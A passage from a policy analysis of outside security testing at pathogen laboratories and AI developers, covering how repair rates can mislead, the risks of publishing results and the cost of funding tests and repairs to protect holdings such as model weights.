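| The kinds of system in and out of scope | Whether the test covered the dangerous holdings | "Research network" may leave out the server that matters |
| The grade of attacker the testers imitated | Which threats the result applies to | Testers may call a three-week test a simulation of a state |
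| The share of serious faults repaired within 90 days | Whether managers act on findings | The one fault still open may lead to the weights |
| Whether a repeat attack reached the marker file | Whether the repairs closed that route | Other routes may remain |

The repair rate needs a careful definition. Suppose testers find 10 serious faults and 90 trivial ones, and the organisation repairs all the trivial ones but only four of the serious ones. It can truthfully report that it repaired 94 percent of the faults.

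Publication can also attract attackers, since a named laboratory with a poor repair rate looks like an easy target. Publication could wait until testers have repeated the attack or a fixed deadline has passed. Or a funder could publish combined figures for 20 laboratories and give individual results only to regulators and to partners who share the laboratories' systems. This would make it harder for thieves to identify the weak laboratories, but it would also shield those laboratories from public pressure to make repairs.

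### Testers as one more way in

Outside testers can leave behind a way into the systems they test, as they probably did in CISA's 2024 case. Whether this is a good reason to refuse a test depends on how much risk the test would remove.

In the invented figures from the previous section, a test lowers the chance of a successful attack by 1.2 percentage points at the large developer and by 3.5 points at the laboratory with money for repairs. If the testers themselves had a 1 in 500 chance of causing a theft, they would add 0.2 points to the risk, cancelling only a small part of the benefit. At an organisation that had already found and repaired nearly all its faults, the same testers might do as much harm as good.

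The organisation can reduce the added risk by having the testers work on its own machines, so that no passwords or reports leave the building. It can also ask the testing company when its own security was last tested. A company that refuses to answer is a poor choice for a laboratory or developer with dangerous holdings.

### How many faults stay open

The best figures on repairs are Cobalt's, from the previous section. No comparable figures exist for pathogen laboratories or leading AI developers.

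The 61-day repair time for serious faults at large companies understates the delay because it excludes faults that are never repaired. Suppose a large company has 100 serious faults, repairs 60 of them after 61 days each and leaves the other 40 open all year. The repaired faults account for 3,660 days of exposure and the unrepaired ones for 14,600, or about 80 percent of the total.

If the company repaired faults twice as fast but repaired no more of them, its total exposure would fall by only 10 percent. If it kept its slow pace but repaired 81 faults, matching the rate among small companies in Cobalt's data, exposure would fall by 35 percent. Managers who set a target for average repair time may therefore encourage staff to hurry through the easy faults and leave the hard ones.

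Repair deadlines work better when they also cover faults that can't be fixed quickly. American federal agencies must now fix certain particularly dangerous vulnerabilities within three days, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The agency in the SILENTSHIELD exercise took over two weeks to install an available update, so a three-day limit could have made a real difference. The same limit would make no sense for a laboratory that has to redesign its network or wait for its annual closure to update a fan controller. For those faults, the laboratory could agree on a temporary protection, such as disconnecting the controller from the office network, and a date for the full repair.

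### What more money would buy

The most ambitious proposal is a national effort to make SL5 possible, which people behind RAND's report on model weights call for in an essay published by the American think tank IFP. Most of the money, tens of billions of dollars, would go towards building highly secure data centres that the government owns and runs with private partners. Small pilot sites would come first.

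The essay also proposes that the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, which would fill a gap that no commercial contract can. They would use flaws unknown to the software's makers, break into buildings and start some attacks with an employee's login. The developer would have to fix any critical flaws they found quickly.

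A quarterly schedule may be too fast, though. A developer that took 61 days to make each repair would have about a month left before the next attack, and unrepaired faults could accumulate. A yearly exercise with smaller retests in between would give staff more time to repair faults and would use fewer of the government's scarce experts.

Charitable money would prevent more harm per dollar at small organisations. In the previous section's invented example, a laboratory's test costs $300,000, and the test with repairs costs $1.3 million. A funder with $13 million could test 43 such laboratories and prevent about $30 million of expected harm, or test ten and repair their faults and prevent $35 million. Funding repairs is only slightly better because they are expensive. If they cost $300,000 instead of $1 million, the same budget would pay for tests and repairs at 21 laboratories and prevent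 about $74 million of expected harm.

Many repairs may be cheap, since CISA's testers mostly got in through old passwords and careless settings. A funder could reduce the cost further by employing engineers whom several institutes share. Twenty engineers at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year and could serve 100 institutes if each looked after five. Someone else should test their work, because a funder that both repairs and tests a system has a reason to report that its repairs succeeded.

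With $100 million a year, a funder could attempt a larger project, such as designing open hardware and software that is secure at every level, including the chip. If that worked, every laboratory and developer could use it. But it would take years and wouldn't stop a laboratory from leaving an administrator's password in a shared folder, while the shared engineers could start changing exposed passwords this year.
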